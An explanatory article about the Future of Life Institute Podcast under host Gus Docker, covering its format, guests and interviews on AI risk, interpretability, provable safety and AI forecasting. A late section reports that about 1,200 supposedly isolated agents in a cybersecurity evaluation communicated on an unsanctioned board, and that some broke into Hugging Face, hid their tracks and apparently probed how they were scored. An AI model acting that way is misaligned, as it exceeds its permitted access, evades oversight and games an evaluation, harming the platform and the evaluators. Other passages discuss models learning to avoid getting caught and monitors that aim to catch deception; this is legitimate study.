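# The Future of Life Institute Podcast under Gus Docker, 2022 to 2026

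## What the programme is, who has hosted it and how it is made

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is an interview programme about powerful technologies and their possible dangers, chiefly those of artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, produces and funds it. Gus Docker has hosted it since October 2022, interviewing mostly researchers, policy specialists and campaigners. The feed goes back to 2015, and in 2026 the directory Play Podcasts listed 269 episodes, roughly 310 hours of audio.

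FLI is based in the United States and says its purpose is to steer transformative technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. On the podcast's Apple page, FLI divides its work into educational outreach, grants for risk reduction, and advocacy at the United Nations, in Washington and in the institutions of the European Union. It created the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of principles for governing AI, and in 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Its chair Max Tegmark, its chief executive Anthony Aguirre and its co-founders Jaan Tallinn and Meia Chita-Tegmark have all been guests on the podcast.

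A few terms come up in almost every episode. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems.

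### Conn, Perry and Docker

Three people have done most of the interviewing. Ariel Conn, who worked on FLI's media and outreach, hosted the general interviews of the early years. Lucas Perry started with his own series, the *AI Alignment Podcast*, which ran for 29 episodes from 2018 to 2020, and then became the regular interviewer on the main feed. In autumn 2019, while Perry's series was still running, Conn presented *Not Cool*, a series on climate change with 27 episodes in three months. FLI still lists both as limited series. *Not Cool* is a large part of why 2019 remains the feed's busiest year, with 55 episodes.

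In Perry's last months as host, the podcast covered the repair of the ozone layer, biological risks, the Pentagon's view of climate change and, with the philosopher David Chalmers, virtual worlds. Perry's last listed interview, on 4 March 2022, was a two-hour conversation with Daniela and Dario Amodei about Anthropic, the AI company they had recently helped to found.

The podcast then released no new episodes for seven months. FLI had advertised for a podcast producer in its episode notes in July 2021, but it did not announce a change of host in the notes to the Amodei interview or to the next episode. That episode, released on 6 October 2022, began Docker's run as host. In it, Philip Reiner discussed nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give launch orders.

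Docker studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen. According to his FLI biography, *Gus Docker*, he is active in Effective Altruism Denmark, part of a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. He had previously hosted the *Utilitarian Podcast*, a series of interviews about utilitarian ethics. In June 2024 he was a guest on the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast*, where he was excited about the long-run future despite the risks from AI. He thought the technology of that future was very hard to picture, and compared its distance from today to the gap between the Stone Age and today.

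The podcast's own site is unreliable on who hosted which episode. Docker's author page on the FLI site credits him with interviews from 2021, including Avi Loeb's on alien technology and Jaan Tallinn's on surviving the century, which went out more than a year before he started. The credit probably dates from when the archive was moved to a new site. Episode notes from early 2022, by contrast, direct listeners to Perry's Twitter account.

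FLI's *About* page currently lists Docker as host and director. FLI also named him as host of the summer 2026 interviews in two newsletters, *The most urgent warning shot yet* (1 August 2026) and *Dangerously close* (1 September 2026). He probably also conducted the autumn interviews with the filmmaker Tom Cozens (29 September) and with Meia Chita-Tegmark (27 October). FLI's notes to those interviews do not name the interviewer, but they link to Docker's account and to no other presenter's.

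Docker has never been the only voice in the feed. In September and October 2023 it also carried *Imagine a World*, eight episodes in which Guillaume Riesen interviewed winners of FLI's worldbuilding contest. Entrants had to describe a year 2045 in which humanity has avoided climate disaster and major wars and AI has helped to make the world happier. In the first-placed entry, Mako Yass's *To Light*, dove-shaped drones hand out a free life-extending pill, and inspectors test what AI systems really intend before anyone releases them. A team of seven academics submitted *Core Central*, where a single AGI ends up governing the planet. FLI attached a disclaimer to each episode saying that it did not endorse the ideas. (*ProHuman*, which FLI launched in 2026 with the magazine *Foreign Policy* and The Elders, a group of former leaders, is a separate series.)

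### From short parts to long sittings

Docker began with a format very different from Perry's. His thirteen episodes of late 2022 had a median length of 49 minutes, and he usually split a guest's interview into two or three episodes released in successive weeks. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had three episodes, on forecasting AI, how AI could cause a catastrophe, and thinking clearly while the world changes fast. The economist Robin Hanson had two, one on aliens and one on AI. For the AI company founder Connor Leahy and the researcher Neel Nanda, the third part was a "lightning round" on matters mostly outside their field. Nanda's covered 21 questions in 34 minutes, including whether settling Mars should be a priority and what he would advise teenagers.

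The last guest to get this treatment was Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, in May 2023. From Roman Yampolskiy's interview on 26 May onwards, a guest normally got one long episode. The interviews with Dan Hendrycks and Joe Carlsmith that June both ran past two hours and twenty minutes, and Labenz's return in December 2024 to review progress in AI lasted three hours and twenty minutes. The median episode in 2024 was about 87 minutes long. Some are still short, such as the half-hour interview with Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland.

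Until the beginning of 2025, almost all episode titles had the form "X on Y", including that of David Dalrymple's interview of 9 January 2025 on "Safeguarded, Transformative AI". By March, FLI had moved the guest's name to brackets at the end, and many titles since then have stated a claim, such as "Why the AI Race Undermines Safety (with Steven Adler)" and "Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology (with Peter Wildeford)". The claims are the guests', but someone scrolling through the feed sees them under FLI's name and without the context of the hour-long interview.

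By September 2025 FLI was crediting an outside production service, aipodcast.ing, in the episode notes, and it was still doing so in October 2026. The credit is a single line, so it is unclear how Docker and the service divide the work. Episodes now open with a preview before the introduction, and FLI releases them as both video and audio. In July 2026 it also made highlight reels from older interviews with Nora Ammann and Andrea Miotti.

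### Is it weekly?

FLI promises conversations "each week" on the podcast site. It kept to that schedule for the first seven months of Docker's run, releasing 32 episodes, one every Thursday from 6 October 2022 to 11 May 2023. It released only 14 in the next 31 weeks, not counting *Imagine a World*.

On the same basis, the feed carried 13 episodes in late 2022, 33 in 2023 and 24 in 2024. The 2025 figure is 36, or one every ten days, based on the Play Podcasts listing, which showed 50 episodes later than Dalrymple's, 15 of them from 2026. Releases were close to weekly again in August and September 2025, with episodes on 15 August, 22 August, 1 September and 10 September. By spring 2026 they were again about two weeks apart.

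The summer of 2026 was slower still. FLI's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026), an interview with Aguirre, came out on 11 May. It was followed by interviews with Michael Toscano on chatbots and the family and Claire Boine on AI companions. The only new interview in July was *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* (2026), with David Manheim, on the 17th. The August guests were Paul-Enguerrand Fady on biosecurity, the journalist Annie Jacobsen, and Benjamin Weinstein-Raun on AI hacking. Cozens's interview came out at the end of September. The pace then picked up, with Garrison Lovely, Sherry Turkle and Meia Chita-Tegmark in October and Max Tegmark on 13 November. That makes at least twelve interviews in just under 27 weeks. Play Podcasts labels the programme "fortnightly", which is the better description of its schedule since May 2023.

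### Regular guests and borrowed episodes

Five guests had given Docker three or more interviews by January 2025. Aguirre's two interviews with him came after that date.

| Guest | Role at the time | Interviews | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | Head of the AI company Conjecture | 6 | 19 and 26 January, 2 February, 13 and 20 April 2023; 22 November 2024 |
| Anders Sandberg | Researcher, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 3 | 15, 22 and 29 December 2022 |
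| Ajeya Cotra | Researcher, Open Philanthropy | 3 | 27 October, 3 and 10 November 2022 |
| Neel Nanda | Independent AI safety researcher | 3 | 9, 16 and 23 February 2023 |
| Nathan Labenz | Host of *The Cognitive Revolution* | 3 | 4 and 11 May 2023; 5 December 2024 |
| Anthony Aguirre | Head of FLI | 2 | 13 March 2025; 11 May 2026 |

These counts overstate how often the early guests visited, because the split format turned one visit into several episodes. Sandberg, Cotra and Nanda each appeared in a single run of three weeks, and Leahy's six interviews came from three visits. Hendrycks is not in the table because he appeared only twice, in June and November 2023, but his interviews total four and a half hours, compared with less than two and a half for Cotra. Samuel Hammond's two interviews, in October 2023 and August 2024, total about the same time as Hendrycks's. Leahy leads in both number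 of episodes and total time, with more than seven and a half hours by the end of 2024.

Labenz also appears as an interviewer in some cross-posts, episodes that another podcast made first and FLI republished in its feed. In July 2023 he questioned Tallinn about his model of AI risk and about pausing giant AI experiments, and in January 2024 he talked to the entrepreneur Flo Crivello about AI as a new form of life. FLI marked both as "Special". In a third, from early 2026, he interviewed Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, on *The Cognitive Revolution*. Anyone judging Docker's questioning has to leave these out, along with the two episodes from January 2023 in which FLI's Emilia Javorsky interviewed Sean Ekins, who had reversed a drug-discovery algorithm and found that it produced the nerve agent VX. Excluding the three 2023 episodes hosted by Labenz and Javorsky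 reduces Docker's total for that year from 33 to 30.

### Nuclear war and other subjects

Docker's first three interviews were about nuclear weapons. In the first, he and Reiner discussed the old technology in command systems, the incentives of nuclear states and a crisis communications project called CATALINK. The next two guests were atmospheric scientists who study nuclear winter, the hypothesis that soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, dim sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the war.

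Brian Toon's interview, on 13 October 2022, began with asteroid impacts and the discovery of nuclear winter, then compared volcanoes and asteroids with nuclear weapons. The comparison is useful because nobody can test nuclear winter by experiment, but eruptions and impacts have put particles into the upper atmosphere before. Toon and Docker then discussed how life survived the impact of 65 million years ago, how humanity could go extinct, what would happen to food production, and whether geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) could prevent a nuclear winter.

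Alan Robock followed a week later. He and Docker discussed a war between India and Pakistan, the choice of targets, why the world has so many warheads, and the collapse of societies in a nuclear winter. Going by the chapter times, the last 13 of the 41 minutes covered scepticism about nuclear winter and questions that research has not answered.

Annie Jacobsen, who wrote *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, discussed an earlier stage, the war itself. Her interview of 5 April 2024 gives a second-by-second timeline of how a nuclear war could happen, from who would launch an attack, through detection and the first critical seconds, to the decisions people would have to make under time pressure. The first critical seconds alone take up ten minutes of the interview. Later parts cover submarines, interceptor missiles and cyberattacks. A scenario like this conveys how fast a war could unfold but cannot establish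 how likely one is. Docker had addressed that question more directly three months earlier with Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the philanthropic adviser Longview. That episode has chapters on whether nuclear weapons cause a stable peace and whether people have overestimated the nuclear risk.

Episodes mainly about something other than AI have become rarer. Judging by titles and chapter lists, there were six among the thirteen in late 2022: the three nuclear ones, Hanson on aliens, and two of Sandberg's, on the limits of physics and the value of the future. (Vincent Boulanin's two, on AI in nuclear weapons systems and in the military more widely, could be counted either way.) In 2023 there were about three among 33: Maryanna Saenko on venture capital, Johannes Ackva on climate change and Leahy's lightning round. A looser count might add a few, such as Tobias Baumann's two on the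 risk of astronomical suffering. The share partly recovered in 2024, to five of 24, with Robichaud, Jacobsen, Robinson, Christian Ruhl on preventing a third world war and Anousheh Ansari on innovation prizes.

Only one of the twelve or more interviews between May and mid-November 2026 seems not to have been about AI. Jacobsen returned in August for that interview and described the first 24 hours of an attack with a biological weapon. The other biosecurity interview that month, *How AI Shifts the Offense-Defense Balance in Biosecurity* (2026), approached the subject through AI.

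The older archive covered a wider range of topics. When it held about 225 episodes, FLI filed 103 under AI, 37 under climate and environment, 20 under nuclear and 9 under biotechnology, though *Not Cool* alone can account for 27 of the climate episodes. Climate change is still among the four risks in the podcast's description on Apple, but FLI's main website now lists its three focus areas as AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons.

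## Connor Leahy's interviews and the technical answers to AI risk

Connor Leahy has returned so often that a listener can follow his case for extinction risk across almost four years. He co-founded EleutherAI, a group that trains and releases open-source AI models, as he said in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*. He met Gabriel Alfour at EleutherAI. The two founded Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, in 2022, according to Clearer Thinking, another interview podcast.

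In his first interview with Docker, FLI's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023), Leahy discusses what separates people from chimpanzees and how soon AGI might arrive. In the next, *Connor Leahy on AI Safety and Why the World is Fragile*, he gives his first account of how things could go wrong.

Leahy would not describe the scenario he thought most likely, for fear of giving someone ideas. He talked instead about the person who put poison into bottles of Tylenol, an American painkiller, and about the copycats who followed. Nobody had needed tamper-proof seals before, because nobody had thought of the attack. Leahy thought societies stay safe largely because few people want to kill strangers, and those who do are seldom clever. He thought an AI system with no scruples, endless patience and many copies of itself would remove that protection, even at ordinary human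 intelligence. He still regarded human misuse as one of the better outcomes. He mainly expected AI to look harmless until systems suddenly began to do things that nobody had asked for.

Docker did not challenge Leahy's incorrect claim that the scientists at Los Alamos went ahead with the first nuclear test despite a calculated 30% chance of setting the atmosphere on fire. They had concluded that such a fire was practically impossible.

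### Grown, not written

Leahy came back on 22 November 2024 to discuss *The Compendium*, an introduction to extinction risk for readers with no technical background, which he wrote with Alfour, Adam Shimi, Chris Scammell and Andrea Miotti. That episode, FLI's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), has the fullest version of his argument on the podcast.

Programmers write ordinary software line by line. To make a modern AI system, developers collect a huge amount of data and let a training process grow a program that fits it, and nobody can read the result. Leahy compared this with Oracle's database software, which by one former employee's account has about 20 million lines of badly documented code. Every small change requires days of testing and breaks thousands of tests. Ordinary software therefore stops improving when it gets too complicated for its makers. Neural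 networks are at least as tangled, but developers can keep making them more capable by adding data and chips, whether or not anyone understands them. Developers cannot check a network function by function. They can run evaluations, but these show only how it behaves in the cases somebody thought to try.

There is also no theory that would predict what the next system will be able to do. Leahy wants a science of intelligence that could support statements like "to drive a car, a system must be at least this intelligent". No theorem of that kind exists for driving or research. The closest thing he could name was the theorem that any method that sorts *n* items by comparing pairs needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons.

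Developers do have scaling laws, curves that predict how a model's loss (roughly, its average error in guessing the next piece of text) will fall as they add data, parameters and compute. Leahy accepts the curves but thinks they are nearly useless for predicting what a model will be able to do. The loss falls smoothly while particular abilities can appear abruptly, and nobody can convert a loss figure into a list of abilities. He made a similar complaint in January 2023, saying that there was no theory for working out how large a model must be to learn a given task.

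The next step takes AI past human level. Leahy sees intelligence as a bundle of smaller tasks, many of which AI could already do in 2024. A system that can do everything a person can do at a computer can also do AI research, and its owner can copy it onto many chips. The copies can work without rest and immediately share what they learn. Leahy expected superintelligence to follow within about six months. The system would then control what happens, and people's wishes would affect the outcome only if someone had already managed to build them into the system.

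Docker asked why companies' progress in getting chatbots to behave did not count towards that. Their main technique at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Leahy had explained his objection to RLHF in FLI's *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research* (2023). If a model threatens a user and gets a thumbs down, he argued, it may learn not to threaten people, not to get caught, or to avoid some irrelevant word in its answer, and nobody can look inside the model to tell which. In 2024 he added the example of a dog that has been fed breakfast by one owner and begs the other for a second.

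Leahy conceded that RLHF makes better products, and that people could solve alignment step by step if developers stopped after each new model until they understood it thoroughly. He objected to the size of the steps developers were taking.

### Why companies build it anyway

Leahy compared the AI companies to tobacco firms playing for time. Docker objected that tobacco firms wanted money, while the founders of AI companies also want to create a better world. Leahy agreed, and said *The Compendium* sorts the builders into five groups: utopians who think AGI is safe in their own hands, big technology companies seeking power, accelerationists who think all technology is good, a few zealots who would welcome humanity's replacement, and opportunists. He worried most about the utopians, because a good enough future can seem to justify any risk. The people still at these companies do not take the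 danger seriously enough to stop, because anyone who did would have left.

Docker then brought up China. He considered it a live argument that someone else would build AGI first, because he didn't think the Chinese government's philosophy should rule the world forever. Leahy replied that the argument is "live, but it's wrong". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other side does. Leahy said the AGI race is different because an AGI built in a hurry kills everyone regardless of who built it, so if America joined China in racing, everybody would just die slightly sooner.

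Leahy's logic is fine, but his conclusion follows only if an American company and a Chinese one would both have close to zero chance of controlling their AGI. Someone who put the chances at, for illustration, 70% for the American company and 40% for the Chinese one, and who thought nobody could stop the Chinese one, would have a reason to race. The interview does little to establish that both chances are close to zero. Near the end, Leahy himself said that he had not justified much of the extinction risk in the conversation, and he referred listeners to *The Compendium* for that.

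Docker's best objection was that AI agents might get stuck where self-driving cars had, at a point where being almost reliable enough is worth very little. At 18 he had decided not to get a driving licence because self-driving cars seemed so close. Leahy replied by imagining progress that has taken a century to reach 3 units and doubles every two years. At a steady pace, reaching 100 units would take more than 3,000 years, but with doubling it takes about ten. The arithmetic is right, but his argument depends on the missing reliability lying on the same curve, which is what Docker doubted. Events have since favoured Leahy, at least for software. By late 2026, AI agents often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

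### Cognitive emulation

In 2023 Leahy still had a technical proposal of his own. He presented it on 13 April in FLI's *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023) and summarised it a week later. The Cognitive Revolution also rebroadcast the FLI interview.

A cognitive emulation, or CoEm, would be a system of many parts, some of them neural networks and some ordinary software, that solves problems the way a person would. It would give the user an answer and a causal story, which is a chain of human-like steps explaining why the system made its choices and why the result deserves trust. If asked to design a bridge, for example, it would estimate the loads, choose materials and check the stresses, and an engineer could inspect each step, whereas a single large network would produce only the design.

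In their essay *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal* (2023), Leahy and Alfour argued for imitating human reasoning because people have long experience of minds with roughly human abilities. People know what mistakes such minds make and about how far a chain of ordinary reasoning can get. A system confined to that kind of reasoning should have similar limits. A system free to reach its goal by any route may find one that no person would have thought of, and nobody can tell in advance what its limits are. Leahy and Alfour used "magic" to mean anything in a system that its makers cannot explain, and they wanted as little of it as possible. They meant that the system should reason like a person, whatever hardware or code it used, not that it should simulate the brain.

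According to the chapter list of the April interview, Docker and Leahy spent ten minutes on machine learning versus explainability, twelve on whether human data makes an AI human, and about six on whether anyone would want human-like AI. All three topics raise difficulties for the plan. If some of the parts are neural networks, those parts will still be opaque. A network trained on human writing learns to produce what people write, but not necessarily by the steps a person would take. And customers may well prefer a stronger, opaque system to a weaker, explainable one.

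Leahy was not optimistic either. When Docker asked a week later whether interpretability research could keep up with the pace of AI, he said he expected neither that research nor CoEm to work in time. He called CoEm, his own proposal, a compromise. With fifty years, he would have worked on formal mathematical theories of agents, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had done. He did not think he had that long, so he wanted to move as far from black-box AI as time allowed.

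The idea was still a topic in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* in June 2023. It had no chapter of its own in the 2024 interview, by which time Leahy's first priority was to buy time through policy. Conjecture kept part of it as "cognitive software" in a December 2024 roadmap, but the leading AI companies have stayed with large neural networks. Leahy seems to have given technical work a lower priority. A profile based on his appearance on The Jim Rutt Show quotes him as saying that most of it "makes sense after a ban".

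### Neel Nanda and looking inside the network

CoEm would avoid opaque networks as far as possible, whereas Neel Nanda, another of Docker's guests in early 2023, wanted to understand them through mechanistic interpretability. This is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. A researcher picks one behaviour, finds the parts of the network that seem to produce it, and guesses how they do so. The researcher then alters or removes those parts to see whether the output changes as expected.

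Nanda's best-known result is an example of successful interpretability research. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It used a method that a programmer would be unlikely to choose. It turned each number into an angle, stored the angle's sine and cosine, and combined them using the trigonometric identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. It then picked the answer whose angle best matched the sum. The researchers worked this out from the network's weights and confirmed it by deleting the relevant parts.

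Someone who can do this to a large model could check whether it is deceiving its users, even where its behaviour might not reveal the deception. Nanda had collected safety arguments for this work in his essay *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), including auditing models for deception and helping other alignment researchers see what their methods do. Leahy was friendlier to interpretability than to RLHF. In April 2023 he said that he recommended it to people who did not know where to start, though he saw it as a source of tools and thought it would not solve alignment by itself. He had also heard from someone in the defence industry that the lack of interpretability was the main obstacle to military use of AI, so progress in the field could speed up that use.

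Explaining a frontier model is much harder than explaining how a model does clock arithmetic. Nanda later lowered his expectations in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), and argued for using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the largest in the field, made a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would turn from full explanation to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were working better. Anthropic already builds monitors on them, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

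Leahy was right to doubt that anyone would fully explain these networks in time. But his standard was close to all or nothing, and partial tools that catch some bad behaviour have proved useful enough for a company to run every day.

### David Dalrymple and proof

In his January 2025 interview, David Dalrymple discussed an answer that does not require anyone to understand the network. Dalrymple was then running the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. He had set out the general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), written with Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark of FLI and others.

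The scheme needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification, which states in the same mathematical language what must never happen. The developers then need a proof that, if the world model is accurate, the system will meet the specification, or at least that the probability of a violation stays below some small number. A simple program can check such a proof even if a complicated AI produced it. For an electricity grid, the model would cover generators, lines and demand, and the specification might say that the frequency must stay within certain limits. Operators would switch on an AI controller only if it came with a valid proof.

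This deals directly with Leahy's complaint about evaluations, because a proof covers every case in the model, while a test covers only the cases that someone tried. But the proof does not cover a technician who takes a bribe, or a failure that the modellers left out, and once the task involves people, the list of omissions has no obvious end. Dalrymple and his co-authors partly address these omissions by letting the world model contain uncertainty, so that the proof must hold across a range of possibilities. That helps with quantities the modellers know to be uncertain, but not with things they never thought of. It is also far harder to write "Do not harm anyone" as a formula than to write a frequency limit as one.

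Leahy's remarks about a "security mindset" in April 2023 strengthen the objection. He said that a small hole in a wall may not matter much if attackers probe at random, but that it matters a great deal if a very capable system is looking for it. An omission in a world model is that kind of hole, so the approach looks stronger for narrow engineering systems than for the general-purpose agents that worry Leahy most.

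### How his forecasts have done

Leahy gave his clearest odds on AGI in January 2023: 30% within four or five years, 50% by 2030 or 2035, and 99% by 2100. He also gave a 1% chance that it had already happened and nobody had noticed. He called this his "joke timeline", but he gave reasons for short timelines and thought that only two to five insights were missing, each about as hard as inventing the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The first period ends between January 2027 and January 2028, and either outcome would be consistent with a 30% chance.

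His forecasts of 20 April 2023 are easier to check. He expected Anthropic to catch up with OpenAI, and it did. He thought Chinese companies were far behind and would not catch up soon, which was wrong, because by late 2026 their best models were only months behind the American ones. He also predicted that the world would end before a tenth of the cars on the road were autonomous, but neither has happened.

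One of Leahy's predictions has held up poorly. Docker asked when an AI system might publish a good scientific paper, and Leahy said that by the time one could do real science, it would be too late. If nobody had aligned it by then, he expected people to have little time left, "if any". AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and their alignment is still imperfect, but people are still in charge. Leahy could reply that "little time" has not run out yet, but a forecast becomes less useful the more often it has to be defended this way. The same applies to his remark in November 2024 that the deadline was "in the next couple of years".

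### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* describes roughly 1,200 agents that divided up the work and hid their tracks. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, but only about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

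Leahy's seventh interview, FLI's *What the Hugging Face Incident Reveals About AI Agent Swarms*, came out on 25 November 2026, twelve days after Tegmark's interview on a similar theme. FLI's page for it has a title but no summary, so it doesn't show what Leahy concluded. But his earlier interviews contain predictions that can be compared with the incident.

Some of Leahy's claims hold up well. In early 2023 he expected systems that seemed harmless to start doing things nobody had asked for, and in 2024 he stressed how quickly copies of an AI could share what they learned. Agents that were supposed to be isolated but found a way to pool their work are a fair example of both. Their apparent motive also fits his criticism of training by feedback, since a system rewarded for high scores in training has reason to pay attention to how it is scored.

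Leahy's prediction of what people would see fits the attack less well. In 2024 he expected events to become so confusing that nobody could establish what was happening until it was too late, but METR published an account of the agents' behaviour and reasoning the month after the attack. The incident does not refute him, because he was describing a takeover by much more capable systems, but it does show that investigators can still reconstruct what a large group of agents did.

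His core argument had hardly changed by June 2025, when he said on another podcast, The Great Simplification (2025), that if a more intelligent species wanted humanity's resources, he would expect it to win. He was reusing the comparison between people and chimpanzees from his first interview with Docker, with people now in the chimpanzees' place.

His view of the remedy had changed much more. In early 2023 he was very sceptical of governments trying to slow AGI down, thought the companies were easier to coordinate with, and wanted the Pentagon's research agency to put $10 billion into alignment. That April he said a moratorium on training models larger than GPT-4 would be very hard to achieve politically. By November 2024 he thought no private company should be building AGI, and that the head of Anthropic should ask the president for help in stopping everyone, including Anthropic.

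## Interviews on when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do to the economy

Leahy based his dates mostly on judgement. Other guests used a forecasting method, which is easier to check because a critic can see which step went wrong. Ajeya Cotra had the most elaborate one, from a report she wrote in 2020. She explained it in FLI's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, released on 27 October 2022.

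Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if its owners sold it wherever that was profitable. Growth would rise from 2 to 3% a year to 20 to 30%. The owners might instead keep the AI for military use, in which case this growth would not happen.

### Biological anchors

Cotra started with a cruder forecast as a check on her detailed model, and would have wanted to know why if the two had differed widely. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule estimates the odds of an event that has never happened by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 70 years of AI research without transformative AI, the rule gives a chance of 20/91, or 22%, for the next 20 years and about 50% for the next 70.

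The detailed model starts with an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, that the human brain performs about 10^15 simple calculations a second. Evolution had a very long time to make brains efficient, so Cotra guessed that engineers would not do much better, and that AI with human abilities would need about as much computation to run. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had made forecasts from the same premise decades earlier, but they more or less assumed that people would write the program by hand. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to *train* a network of that size.

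The computation needed for training is roughly the product of three numbers: the calculations the network performs each second, the seconds it runs before it learns whether it did well, and the number of such lessons it needs. If a network performing 10^15 calculations per second needs 10^14 lessons (a figure chosen only for illustration) of one second each, training takes 10^29 calculations. If each lesson lasts an hour, it takes 3,600 times as many. Cotra then projected how fast algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and spending would rise, to estimate when somebody could afford the training. She put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 50%.

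By the time of the interview she had moved her estimate to about 2040, mainly because she had changed her assumption about how long the lessons must be. In 2020 she had given a lot of weight to the idea that AI must learn new things as efficiently as people do, a skill a trainer can score only after the AI has tried for hours. Two years later she thought programming might be enough. There is plenty of code to learn from, tests show quickly whether a program works, and an AI that programs well can speed up AI research. If affordable training grows tenfold every three years, needing 3,600 times less of it brings the date forward by almost eleven years, about as much as her whole revision.

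Docker asked why anyone should trust this forecast over a survey by Katja Grace, in which about 700 machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than human workers by 2059. Cotra thought the respondents had not thought very hard. They gave later dates for some individual tasks, such as automating mathematics research, than for all tasks together. She also mentioned a contest in which forecasters expected AI to reach 50% on two benchmarks in about 2026, but it did so in 2022.

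Her prediction about programming has held up very well. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. Docker summed up her view of progress as a game of scale, and she agreed. She named a shortage of training data as one of the few things that could make her dates badly wrong, although companies could pay experts to write more and models could generate some. The date itself is still untested, since no large economy is growing at anything like 20%.

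### Robin Hanson and the thirty-year booms

As a student in Chicago in the early 1980s, Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, read that AI was about to transform the economy. He believed it, and in 1984 he moved to Silicon Valley to take part. In *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), released four weeks after Cotra's interview, he described bursts of excitement and worry roughly every 30 years since the 1910s, and an earlier one in the 1820s about machines taking everyone's jobs. He said that each time a small, passionate group predicted a break with the trend, but the trend continued. After five such failures, he said, the next group deserves odds of perhaps one in five at most.

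A one-in-five chance of something this large would be enormous, and Hanson granted that it could be worth attention. But he declined to give a number for the chance of fast AI progress, saying only that it was above one in a thousand, his starting estimate for UFOs being alien craft.

Hanson preferred to extrapolate. Most of the world's income pays for human work, and the share that pays for computers and software has grown slowly. His method was to compare how much that share has grown in 20 years with how much it must still grow to match the share that pays for human work. If the remaining growth is five times as large, it would take a century at the same pace. When Hanson had tried this in the past, he got several centuries. He allowed that something else could happen first, such as a collapse of civilisation, a sudden leap in AI, or working emulations of human brains, which he thought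 could make the economy double every month.

Hanson's interview is strong because he said what evidence would count against his view. He looked for it in share prices, jobs and paying customers. Technology shares had risen less than in the dot-com boom. In a study of 900 kinds of job in the United States, he had found no change between 1999 and 2019 in what made a job likely to be automated, and no sign that automation had affected wages or the number of workers. He had also bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that products like GPT-3 would bring in less than a billion dollars over about ten years.

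OpenAI released ChatGPT six days after the interview, and its revenue passed that mark long ago. This error is serious because Hanson had called commercial traction the most direct sign of all. His prediction about jobs held up better. Nearly three years later, Docker told the economist Basil Halperin that AI had still not had a massive effect on unemployment.

Hanson also thought it was too early for most work on AI safety. He argued that nobody could have designed brakes before seeing a car, and he first wanted evidence of AI getting out of control in high-stakes applications. Docker worried that this evidence might come too late. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to come close to meeting Hanson's condition.

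### From 20% of tasks to all of them

Hanson's extrapolation assumes that machines will keep taking over work at the same pace as in the past. Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, modelled what happens if each advance makes the next one come sooner. He discussed the model in FLI's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (8 September 2023). About sixteen minutes of the episode cover a three-year takeoff, meaning that three years pass between AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them.

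In *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*, an interview that year on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Davidson explained why the gap might close fast. He said that by the time AI can do 20% of cognitive work in general, it may already do 40 or 50% of the work in AI research, so progress will have sped up before most of the economy is affected. After one more year, the systems might have a "10x bigger brain", which he compared to the step from chimpanzees to people. He thought that could easily be enough to close the gap.

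Only slightly more cautious numbers give a three-year takeoff. Suppose, for illustration, that doing all the tasks takes a thousand times as much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) as doing 20% of them. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, closing that gap takes six years. If AI then does half of the research, people can concentrate on the other half, and the work goes up to twice as fast. At double speed, effective compute grows tenfold every year, and closing the gap takes three years. Davidson's one-year case uses the same calculation with a tenfold gap.

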